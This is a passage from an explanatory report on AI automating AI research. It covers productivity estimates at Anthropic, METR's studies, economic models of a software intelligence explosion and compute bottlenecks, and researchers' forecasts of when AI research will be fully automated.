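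Researchers who work faster still have to wait for chips. Kwa borrows a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research equals the speed-up in labour raised to the power of 0.55, multiplied by the increase in compute raised to the power of 0.45. The table applies Amdahl's law and this rule, with compute held fixed, to three estimates of how much faster Anthropic's people work. The middle estimate comes from a staff survey about Mythos Preview.

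| Estimate | Gain per person | Most of the old job that AI can leave unchanged | Implied pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa's simple model | 2.8 times | 35% | 1.8 times |
| Staff survey, Mythos Preview | 4 times | 25% | 2.1 times |
| Staff polls, best internal model | 12 times | 8% | 3.9 times |

In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that AI was "well short" of doubling the company's overall pace, and it didn't treat the fourfold answer as a measure of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the answer means Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up to have every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, at full quality and without burnout. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

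Cotra, however, finds that a gain of around twelvefold fits METR's doubling surprisingly well. Better models come from both more training compute and better methods, and faster research speeds up only the methods. If each contributed half of past progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra estimates perhaps 2.5 to 3 times, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain. Better methods require both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments get no extra compute, the researchers' speed-up must be the square of the methods' speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, which raises Cotra's estimate to about 10 times today.

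The chain shows that a huge gain for individuals and a doubling of progress can both be true, but it is much weaker evidence that the polls are right. Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain, and the same steps would have made a reported gain of 5 look reasonable too.

### How well people judge their own speed

METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, used in the company's February 2026 risk report, for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, METR worried that people are bad at answering this kind of question, as it had found in its own trial.

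In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The developers listed real tasks from their projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* reports that the developers predicted AI would make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

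This result is out of date as a measure of AI's usefulness, because the models were far weaker and many of the developers were still getting used to the tools. The gap between how fast people felt they were working and their measured speed is harder to dismiss, especially when the evidence for a twelvefold gain is a Slack poll of people's own estimates.

In February 2026, METR reported problems with a follow-up study. It had cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who had several agents running at once. The raw results pointed towards a speed-up. METR thought AI was likely helping developers more than in early 2025, but called its data very weak evidence of how much.

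METR then returned to surveys. In the one it published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. In retrospect, respondents also thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time that developers in METR's trial were working more slowly with AI than without it. The respondents' estimate may still be right, because they were different people doing different work from the developers in the trial.

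The newest experiment compares two AI models, which avoids the problem of finding people willing to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, every participant had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned each person to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times over the older model. This was a small pilot on one task with a clear score, the kind of work that suits AI best, but the speed-up comes from measured results rather than participants' estimates of their own productivity.

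## Could the speed-up feed on itself?

AI progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips if each software improvement made AI researchers productive enough to find the next one sooner. The most detailed published estimates put the chance of this at roughly even, assuming AI has already taken over all AI research. The estimates depend mostly on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much extra researchers can achieve without extra chips, and nobody has measured either well.

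METR found a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic, but that doesn't show whether the pace will keep rising, as it would in an explosion. A company that hands half its research to AI may go twice as fast and then stay at that pace.

### When progress accelerates

The usual model comes from the economics of growth. Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much useful AI work a company gets from a given stock of chips, and let R be research effort. Then:

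growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here c is a constant, and λ (lambda) measures how well research divides among many workers. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by only 2^0.6, or about 1.5, because they duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the pace by 29% if effort stays the same.

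While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in step with A. Putting A in place of R gives:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

The pace therefore rises only if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually write this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1, a slowdown that people in this debate call a fizzle. The table shows two invented cases in which the first doubling of efficiency takes 100 days.

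| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.93 times | 1.11 times |
| Second doubling | 93 days | 111 days |
| Third doubling | 87 days | 123 days |
| Fourth doubling | 81 days | 137 days |
| Eleventh doubling | 50 days | 283 days |

However many of the shrinking times in the left-hand column are added together, the total never exceeds about 1,490 days. Taken literally, the equation implies that software would become infinitely good in just over four years, a point mathematicians call a singularity. In practice some physical limit would stop the process first, so the equation only describes the early part of an explosion.

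In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) explain the same tipping point with a single AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two AIs also need two months, and the pace stays constant. If it takes three papers, they finish in a month and a half and progress is accelerating, while if it takes six, they need three months and progress is slowing.

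Software progress can be fast even if the speed-up fizzles out. Eth and Davidson calculate that with r = 0.7 and a first doubling time of one month, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. When they wrote, the best AI systems were perhaps improving by a similar amount each year from software and hardware combined.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research, because r also describes the returns to human research. When effort and efficiency both grow steadily, the gain from extra effort offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. This makes r the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If the number of researchers doubles while efficiency doubles 1.4 times, r is 1.4.

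That is also Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition from 2012 to 2022, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI measured efficiency by the compute needed to train a system to a given standard, and effort by the number of people publishing in the field. The same approach gave 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing systems use data, and 3.5 for programs that solve Boolean satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle. Most of these fields have little in common with language models.

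Eth and Davidson argued that such figures leave out a lot. More efficient training also lets a company build a more capable model, and "post-training" methods such as fine-tuning and better prompts add further gains. Allowing for both, they guessed that r was between 1 and 4. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 because the supply of chips would stop growing in their scenario. They estimated a 30–60% chance of a software explosion if AI could do all the research and hardware stayed constant.

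Five months later, Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, set out the adjustments one by one:

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also gives more capable models | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get ever-larger computers to invent methods for | 1.7 |
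| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Only the starting figure is a direct measurement of r, and it comes from a different branch of AI. The other five steps rely on data of varying quality and much judgement. Without the doubling for more capable models, the final estimate would be well below 1. Davidson and Houlden therefore use a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6, and give about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first.

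Computer hardware shows that a high r isn't enough by itself to make progress accelerate. Davidson earlier estimated r for hardware at about 5 to 7, though these figures may be too high because they attribute gains from experience and mass production to research. Yet computing power became cheaper at a steady rate, because better chips didn't automatically produce more chip designers.

### How fast and how far

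Davidson and Houlden start their simulation when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which gives the company 900 times as much research labour. They assume this extra labour would make software progress only 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8, because the number of chips stays the same and researchers get in each other's way.

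They also estimate how efficient AI training could become. By their rough count, a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations while learning from birth to adulthood, and they assume that training the first fully automated researcher would take 10^28. AI training would therefore have to become 10,000 times more efficient to match human learning. The limit must be higher still, because people spend much of their time on things irrelevant to their jobs and brains have biological constraints. After adding guesses for such factors, they put the limit between 10^6 and 10^16 times the starting efficiency, a range they call a massive uncertainty.

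Thousands of simulated runs gave these odds:

| Progress at the recent overall rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

These are years of total AI progress. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software and half to compute. Only software improves in the simulation, so three years of total progress requires six years' worth of software gains.

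With all the inputs at their medians, the model's formula produces surprisingly little further acceleration after the initial jump. Software doubles about every 11 days at the start, compared with every three months before. The pace rises by only about a sixth over roughly twelve weeks, then falls as software nears its ceiling. Software doubles about 26 times in the first year, compared with 32 if the pace had stayed at eight times the old rate. Those 26 doublings count as a little over three years of overall progress.

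So the big jump comes from the arrival of a huge workforce, and feedback mostly keeps the pace from collapsing afterwards. Without feedback, the same workforce would manage only about 11 doublings in the year as ideas got harder to find. In this model, the size of the initial jump matters at least as much for the first year as whether r is above 1, which is the subject of much of the public argument. Davidson and Houlden say that a more extreme outcome, ten years of progress in one, would require the limits of software to be more than ten powers of ten away and returns to stay favourable until software came close to those limits.

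### More researchers, same chips

The most serious objection is that AI research depends on experiments, which need chips. If a company had a million AI researchers but the same data centre as before, many of them might be left waiting to run their experiments.

How bad the queue gets depends on how well labour can stand in for compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If labour and compute start out equally important, then:

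effective effort = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)

At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of the product of labour and compute. Below 1, increasing one input adds little without more of the other, while above 1, enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. The table shows how much effective effort rises when labour grows while the number of chips stays fixed.

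| AI labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times as much | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 10,000 times as much | 2.0 times | 100 times | 2,550 times |

At σ = 0.5, adding researchers can at most double effective effort, so the feedback soon dies out whatever the value of λ/β. At σ = 1, the feedback is weaker but continues. Labour has a weight of only one half, which halves r, so the accelerating case from earlier (λ = 0.6, β = 0.5) drops from 1.2 to 0.6. Davidson and Houlden assume σ = 1 and include this halving in their estimate of r. Their median is still above 1 because their figures imply a β of 0.25, which means that ideas become harder to find at a slower rate than in the earlier case.

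The top row shows why the question is hard to settle from experience. With ten times the labour, the three cases differ by a factor of about two, which noise in a real company's records could easily hide. But with 10,000 times the labour, they differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

Existing estimates conflict. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a GovAI working paper (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), summarises a 2025 study in which Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found, from the limited data available, that a software explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is not known whether experiments have to grow this way.

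Software gains also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If better methods let a laptop train a model as good as GPT-3, every researcher could run GPT-3-sized experiments all day. The number of experiments would then grow along with research labour, and the shortage of chips wouldn't get worse. But researchers may learn nothing useful about a system many generations ahead from experiments on a model that size. If experiments have to keep up with the frontier, the larger models use up the computing power saved.

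*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives another estimate. According to an automatically generated summary on the EA Forum, it attributes two-thirds of research output to compute and one-third to labour. In its figures for AI companies, compute grew at a rate of about 1.3, labour at 0.85 and software at 1.1, all in the same units. The weighted average of the two inputs grew at about 1.15, slightly faster than software, so r was just under 1. But if the number of chips is fixed, only labour's one-third share can feed back, so the effective r is about 0.3, far too low for the speed-up to sustain itself.

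Interviews suggest that compute matters less. AI researchers interviewed by the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, expected their research to go 40% more slowly with a tenth of their compute, Davidson and Houlden report. If every tenfold cut in compute had the same effect, compute would get only about 22% of the credit, a third of what Ho and Whitfill gave it. But people are poor judges of their own research speed, and an answer about one-tenth of the compute may not apply to one-thousandth.

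Eth and Davidson suggest several ways AI researchers could get by with fewer chips. They could rely on small experiments, since OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. They could also check code for bugs before running it, think harder about which experiments are worth doing, and stop each one as soon as the answer is clear. Prompting, fine-tuning and building better software around a model already need relatively little compute. The field might even move away from machine learning towards systems that researchers design by hand. That approach was less successful for decades because compute kept getting cheaper while researchers didn't. In an intelligence explosion with a fixed number of chips, research labor would instead become cheaper relative to compute.

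The TasteVal results support the point about choosing experiments well, though only for small problems with a clear score.

A related objection is that the simple model treats enough copies of a mediocre researcher as equal to a brilliant one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that this has an absurd consequence: some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates efficiency (how much research a given amount of compute yields on tasks AI can do) from capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all). Efficiency gains are like adding more AI researchers. If those researchers lack research taste, adding more of them may not supply it.

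### Data, training time and physical work

Even with enough chips, a company could run short of training data. Internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even today's pace of progress after 2028, according to Chan and colleagues, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems that surpass them. In mathematics, programming and parts of AI research, models can learn from their own attempts instead, because software can check the results. Biology mostly lacks quick checks, so an intelligence explosion might produce AI that excels at programming and AI research long before it produced AI that was equally good at biology.

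Training also takes time. A frontier run can last three months or more, and a new generation of AI researchers can't start work until the run finishes. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord shows that if every generation takes a fixed time, progress can never become infinite in a finite time, no matter how quickly the improvements grow. That rules out a singularity but not very fast progress. With four generations a year, each ten times better than the last, software would improve 10,000-fold in a year.

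Companies could also shorten training runs. Eth and Davidson suggest that if better methods made training 30 times more efficient, companies could use a factor of three to finish sooner and the remaining factor of ten to train a better model. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the last, any number of runs fits into 20 months. At 75%, they fit into eight months. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their simulation in which runs had to get shorter as progress sped up, and the results barely changed. The calculation assumes that companies can keep shortening runs without losing much quality, which nobody has shown. Companies could also improve an existing model repeatedly instead of training a new one from scratch, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go.

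*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) combines these forces in one number, which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. Below the threshold of 1, each improvement's effect weakens from one development cycle to the next. In this model, once research gets very fast, the length of the cycle limits the acceleration. If companies share or copy improvements, the industry can cross the threshold even if no single company has, so someone watching only one company could miss it.

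Some of the work is physical, such as building data centres, replacing failed chips and running laboratory tests. By Amdahl's law, even a small share of such work would eventually limit the overall speed-up if nothing else changed. This matters much less for a software explosion on existing chips, where most of the physical work has already been done, than for an explosion that also depends on new hardware.

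### Adding chips and money to the loop

So far we have treated the number of chips as fixed, which is unrealistic because companies are still buying them as fast as they can. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology, or chip production. Software can change within days, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build.

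Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) give the most general treatment in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation. They model a network of research sectors in which progress or automation in one makes research in others more productive. They find that growth becomes explosive when the combined feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if the feedback within any single sector is too weak to do so.

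As an invented example, suppose software research and chip research each have an r of 0.8, so the speed-up in each would fade on its own. Suppose also that better chips help software researchers and better software helps chip designers, each with a strength of 0.3 on the same scale. If the two fields advance together, each gets 0.8 from its own progress and 0.3 from the other's, for a total of 1.1, so both accelerate.

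Besides this technological channel, the paper describes an economic one, in which better technology raises output and some of the extra output pays for more research. This is an answer to the compute objection, since a richer economy can buy more chips. But it works only as fast as construction and investment, so it can't support the claim of an explosion within months.

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and only 5% of the work in other research sectors, and growth reaches a singularity within six years. But nobody has yet fully automated software research. They also find that hard-to-automate tasks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over other tasks fast enough. If the last few tasks prove much harder than the rest, however, automation slows down just when explosive growth requires it to be fast.

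The result is best read as a reason not to study software alone. Even if r is below 1 for software, an explosion that also involves chips and money remains possible, though it would probably be slower and easier to see coming.

### The GovAI paper and the sceptics

The GovAI paper, published in September 2026, makes the broadest recent case for taking an explosion seriously. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Some of them work for companies that are trying to automate AI research, so they have inside knowledge and also a stake in how important the subject looks.

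Chan and colleagues argue that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. Even at the current pace of efficiency gains, that workforce would grow 100-fold over months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. They cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of the returns to research, r, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range and nothing else held progress back, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year of today's progress would take about five weeks.

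The work that produced those estimates also puts r below 1 for AI companies after allowing for fixed compute. The two results don't contradict each other, because Chan and colleagues treat compute as a separate obstacle and call the evidence on it mixed. But a reader who remembers only "between 1.2 and 1.9" will be too confident that an explosion will happen. Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion is consistent with the evidence, that current gains from automation are still too small to start one, and that newer systems are probably getting close to the level needed. Because the stakes include losing control of AI, they want governments to find out what is happening inside the companies, find ways to constrain an explosion, and prepare for its effects before knowing whether it will happen.

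A sceptic can accept that AI will do all the research and still expect no explosion. Past gains in software came while compute was growing quickly, so some of the progress that the estimates attribute to researchers may have come from the extra compute. Each increase in scale also made new, easy discoveries possible. Both advantages would disappear if compute stopped growing. By the time AI could do all the research, earlier systems would also have found many of the easier improvements, a problem that Davidson and Houlden acknowledge in their main model. More researchers would then bring a burst of progress that soon slowed. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom Davidson and Houlden cite as sceptics, doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a single tenfold gain in algorithms.

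This is a strong argument, and the most direct accounting for compute supports it. Its main weakness is that researchers have never had almost unlimited skilled labour and a fixed supply of chips, so they have had little reason to find out how much they could learn from each experiment. Past data may therefore understate how well labour can replace compute.

Even a speed-up that fizzles can produce a lot of progress in its first year if it starts from a very high speed, as the 30-fold example shows. A sceptic who expects little change therefore also has to argue that the initial jump will be small. There is some evidence for this at Anthropic, where bottlenecks already seem to absorb much of the productivity gain.

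### Measurements that would decide it

The most useful experiment would vary labour and compute separately. A company could give similar research problems to groups of agents, randomly assign each group a budget of agents and chips, and compare the results. Ho and Whitfill propose randomising compute budgets in this way, studying how findings change with scale, and testing how much software progress comes from better data. The budgets would have to vary widely, because the rival theories' predictions barely differ when labour grows tenfold.

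| Measurement | Points towards an explosion | Points towards a fizzle |
|---|---|---|
| Progress when agents multiply and chips don't | Keeps rising | Soon levels off |
| Small experiments as a guide to frontier models | Stay reliable as models grow | Have to grow with the frontier |
| Successive software doublings on the same compute | Take less and less time | Take longer and longer |
| Time from one model generation to the next | Keeps shrinking | Stays at several months |
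| Research tasks that still need people | Disappear at a steady or rising rate | Include a few that persist |

Faster progress alone wouldn't be enough, because it could come from more chips or a one-off change such as reasoning models. That is why the third row specifies the same compute. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* also tracks how much of each improvement carries over to the successor system, since a fix to one model's training code may be useless for the next.

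Economists also need to measure the return to research when growth isn't steady. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists measuring it "off the balanced growth path" as unfinished work. The formula for r assumes that inputs and outputs grow steadily together, and an explosion would break that assumption immediately. The paper also lists research taste and vision as still needing to be modelled.

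AI companies hold much of the data needed to estimate r. Chan and colleagues say that outsiders would need to know how each company divides its research spending between people, chips for experiments and chips for running automated researchers to estimate it properly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, recommends that companies adopt standard internal measures of automation and that independent groups test the influential models against what happens. It also suggests that planners who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

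## When do forecasters expect full automation?

Most of the detailed forecasts published in 2026 put the full automation of AI research between 2027 and 2032, though at least one prominent sceptic does not expect it until around 2040. Several forecasters brought their dates forward sharply in November, after METR's report on Anthropic, so their forecasts now rely heavily on evidence from one company.

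The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo and best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the group's latest forecasts for two milestones. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company has when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is "top-expert-dominating AI", which could do all white-collar work. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

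Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, forecasts that a frontier model will train its own successor unaided. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives the output of a small mathematical model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, responds to the AI Futures Project's update. The table also includes November statements by Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, researcher Ege Erdil and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and an older survey of AI researchers, as summarised by Sarma and colleagues.

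| Who | Date made | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% for 2027 |
| Clark | Spring 2026 | A frontier model trains its successor unaided | 30% for 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
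| Patel | 13 November 2026 | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | 13 November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Legg | 25 November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| METR's simple model | February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research | Around 2032 |
| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | An intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
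| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |

### Different events, different views

The forecasts in the last two rows come from the same survey but are 69 years apart. Full automation of labour requires companies to put the machines to work, while the other question is only about what machines can do. Sarma and colleagues add that rewording a question can move the median by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

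Legg's 65% is also hard to compare with the other forecasts because it is for "minimal AGI", his term for a system that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. Typical people can't run a frontier AI lab, so minimal AGI could arrive well before AI research is automated.

Erdil and the AI Futures Project, however, disagree about how AI progress works, not about definitions. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts by the end of 2027, while Erdil gives about a 20% chance of something very similar by the end of 2028. The lower estimate is consistent with Erdil's doubt that a software explosion could get far before it fizzles. Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project differ only slightly in their forecasts for the same event, and Mowshowitz would still be surprised to see nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028.

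Clark thinks AI can already do much of the engineering, and that most progress in the field comes from unglamorous engineering rather than flashes of insight. On PostTrainBench, which asks AI agents to fine-tune small open models, the best agents scored 25–28% in April, compared with 51% for versions tuned by human experts. Clark did not forecast full automation for 2027 because AI had not yet shown the creativity that research sometimes needs. If full automation hasn't happened by the end of 2028, Clark will conclude that current methods have a fundamental flaw.

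Patel changed position more than anyone else in the table. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. This progress is a good reason to expect more from AI wherever software can check the answer, but it is weaker evidence about AI's research taste.

### Extending a trend or simulating a company

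The simplest way to get a date is to extend a trend until it reaches some threshold. METR's latest time horizon was about 40 hours, or a working week, and was doubling every 3.6 months. If full automation requires AI that can do a month of human work, about 167 hours, the trend gets there in two more doublings, in summer 2027. If it requires a year of work, or 2,000 hours, the date is summer 2028. With the older doubling time of seven months, the dates become early 2028 and early 2030.

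Nobody knows which threshold is right. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that even automated coding may not correspond to any finite time horizon.

The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which is 33 and 41 times shorter than the benchmark trend implies. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the gap at only a factor of two or three for randomly chosen company tasks, but it also finds horizons about 20 times longer than METR's on tasks that are easy and cheap to check. By Redwood's figures, the same model's horizon is therefore 40 to 60 times longer on these easily checked tasks than on ordinary company work.

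The other method is to simulate the research process many times with different plausible inputs, as Davidson and Houlden did for a software explosion. Unlike a straight-line projection, a simulation can capture a feedback loop, but it requires a more complex model. METR counts 33 adjustable inputs in the AI Futures Project's model and uses only 8 in its own.

### How the AI Futures Model gets its dates

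The model's first milestone is an "automated coder", the point at which a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than give up AI for coding. The August version mainly gets there from "coding uplift", or how many times faster AI makes programmers at the leading companies. Lifland and colleagues also give a stripped-down version that anyone can check. In it, uplift minus one (the part of the speed that comes from AI) doubles at a steady rate:

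months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's central guesses in August were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which is about 4.2 doublings and takes 21 months. The table changes one guess at a time, using other values from the August update.

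| Inputs | Months from August 2026 | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's guesses | 21 | May 2028 |
| Required uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Current uplift of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.04 | 44 | Spring 2030 |

This forecast about 2028 depends mostly on the current uplift, in 2026, which nobody has measured well. Changing that input moves the date by two and a half years, while changing the required uplift hardly moves it, even though the required uplift sounds like the most speculative input. The estimate of 4 for the current uplift comes from an Anthropic staff survey. The estimate of 1.04 comes from METR's troubled follow-up trial, and Kokotajlo treats it as roughly a lower bound.

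The full model then simulates what happens as AI takes over more of the work. It accounts for trends in chips and staff, AI's improving research taste, and the time companies need to train new models before they benefit from better methods. It produces a range of dates for the superhuman AI researcher and the milestones after it.

An earlier version relied on time horizons and was even more sensitive to one input, which controlled whether each doubling of the time horizon became easier than the last. According to METR, changing that input could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project switched its main method to coding uplift partly because people disagreed so strongly about the input's value.

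The August update also used time horizons and company revenue as alternative starting points, and all three gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date. He took some confidence from this. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, partly deferring to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, and Lifland had chosen some inputs after seeing the simple model's results. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measurements would be.

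### The November update

METR's report implied that AI alone had raised the pace of progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. When the group kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's figure, the median arrival date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The dates were later when the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

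This filtering is an unreliable way to get a date. If a model assigns a 4% chance to something that then happens, the model may be right and the outcome merely unlikely, or the model may be wrong. Filtering works only in the first case. Lifland and colleagues looked for a mistake in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

The group also used simpler methods. A straight-line projection of research taste gave July or September 2027, Anthropic's automation levels gave late 2027, and staff estimates of their own speed gave mid-2028. These dates are more believable than February, and they are why the forecast deserves attention. But most of the methods use Anthropic's figures, including its Slack polls and an automation index graded by Claude, so an error in those figures would affect several methods.

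*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes the best case against the update. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later had doubts. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli calculates that doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI.

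Tadepalli also works out that if AI gave researchers a sevenfold gain in speed, well below the twelvefold gain in the Slack polls, Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. The sacrifices that OpenAI's staff said they would make imply a gain of only about 1.3 times. Those staff were comparing current AI with GPT-5.2, a 2025 model, so the 1.3 leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, but it is still far below seven.

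Even if AI takes over AI research in 2027, Tadepalli sees no evidence in METR's report that it would soon surpass experts at everything else, since other fields may need data that AI researchers can't generate on a computer. This objection weakens the 35–65% forecast much more than the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher. I put less weight on Tadepalli's remaining point, that Google DeepMind's recent catch-up shows better internal models matter little, because outsiders don't know how large the internal gap still is.

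### What 25 researchers said

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, published in March 2026. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics (mostly PhD students), three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at non-profits.

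Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. However, in 16 of the interviews, interviewees expressed doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds, most often a shortage of compute. The typical view was that explosive growth could happen but might well be prevented.

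Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automation through steady improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Both groups had reasons for their views besides the evidence. Company staff had seen from the inside how earlier objections failed, but believers are also more likely to join these companies, which need to impress investors. One PhD student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

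The result of 20 out of 25 can't be generalized to the whole field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people. They found seven of the participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion" and recruited ten through contacts and recommendations. People who already worried about the subject were probably more likely to agree to take part.

In the interviews, one company scientist guessed that a 40-hour time horizon might be five doublings away. At the seven-month doubling time METR had reported that spring, five doublings would have taken about three years. METR's estimate reached roughly 40 hours in about 15 months.

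### The record so far

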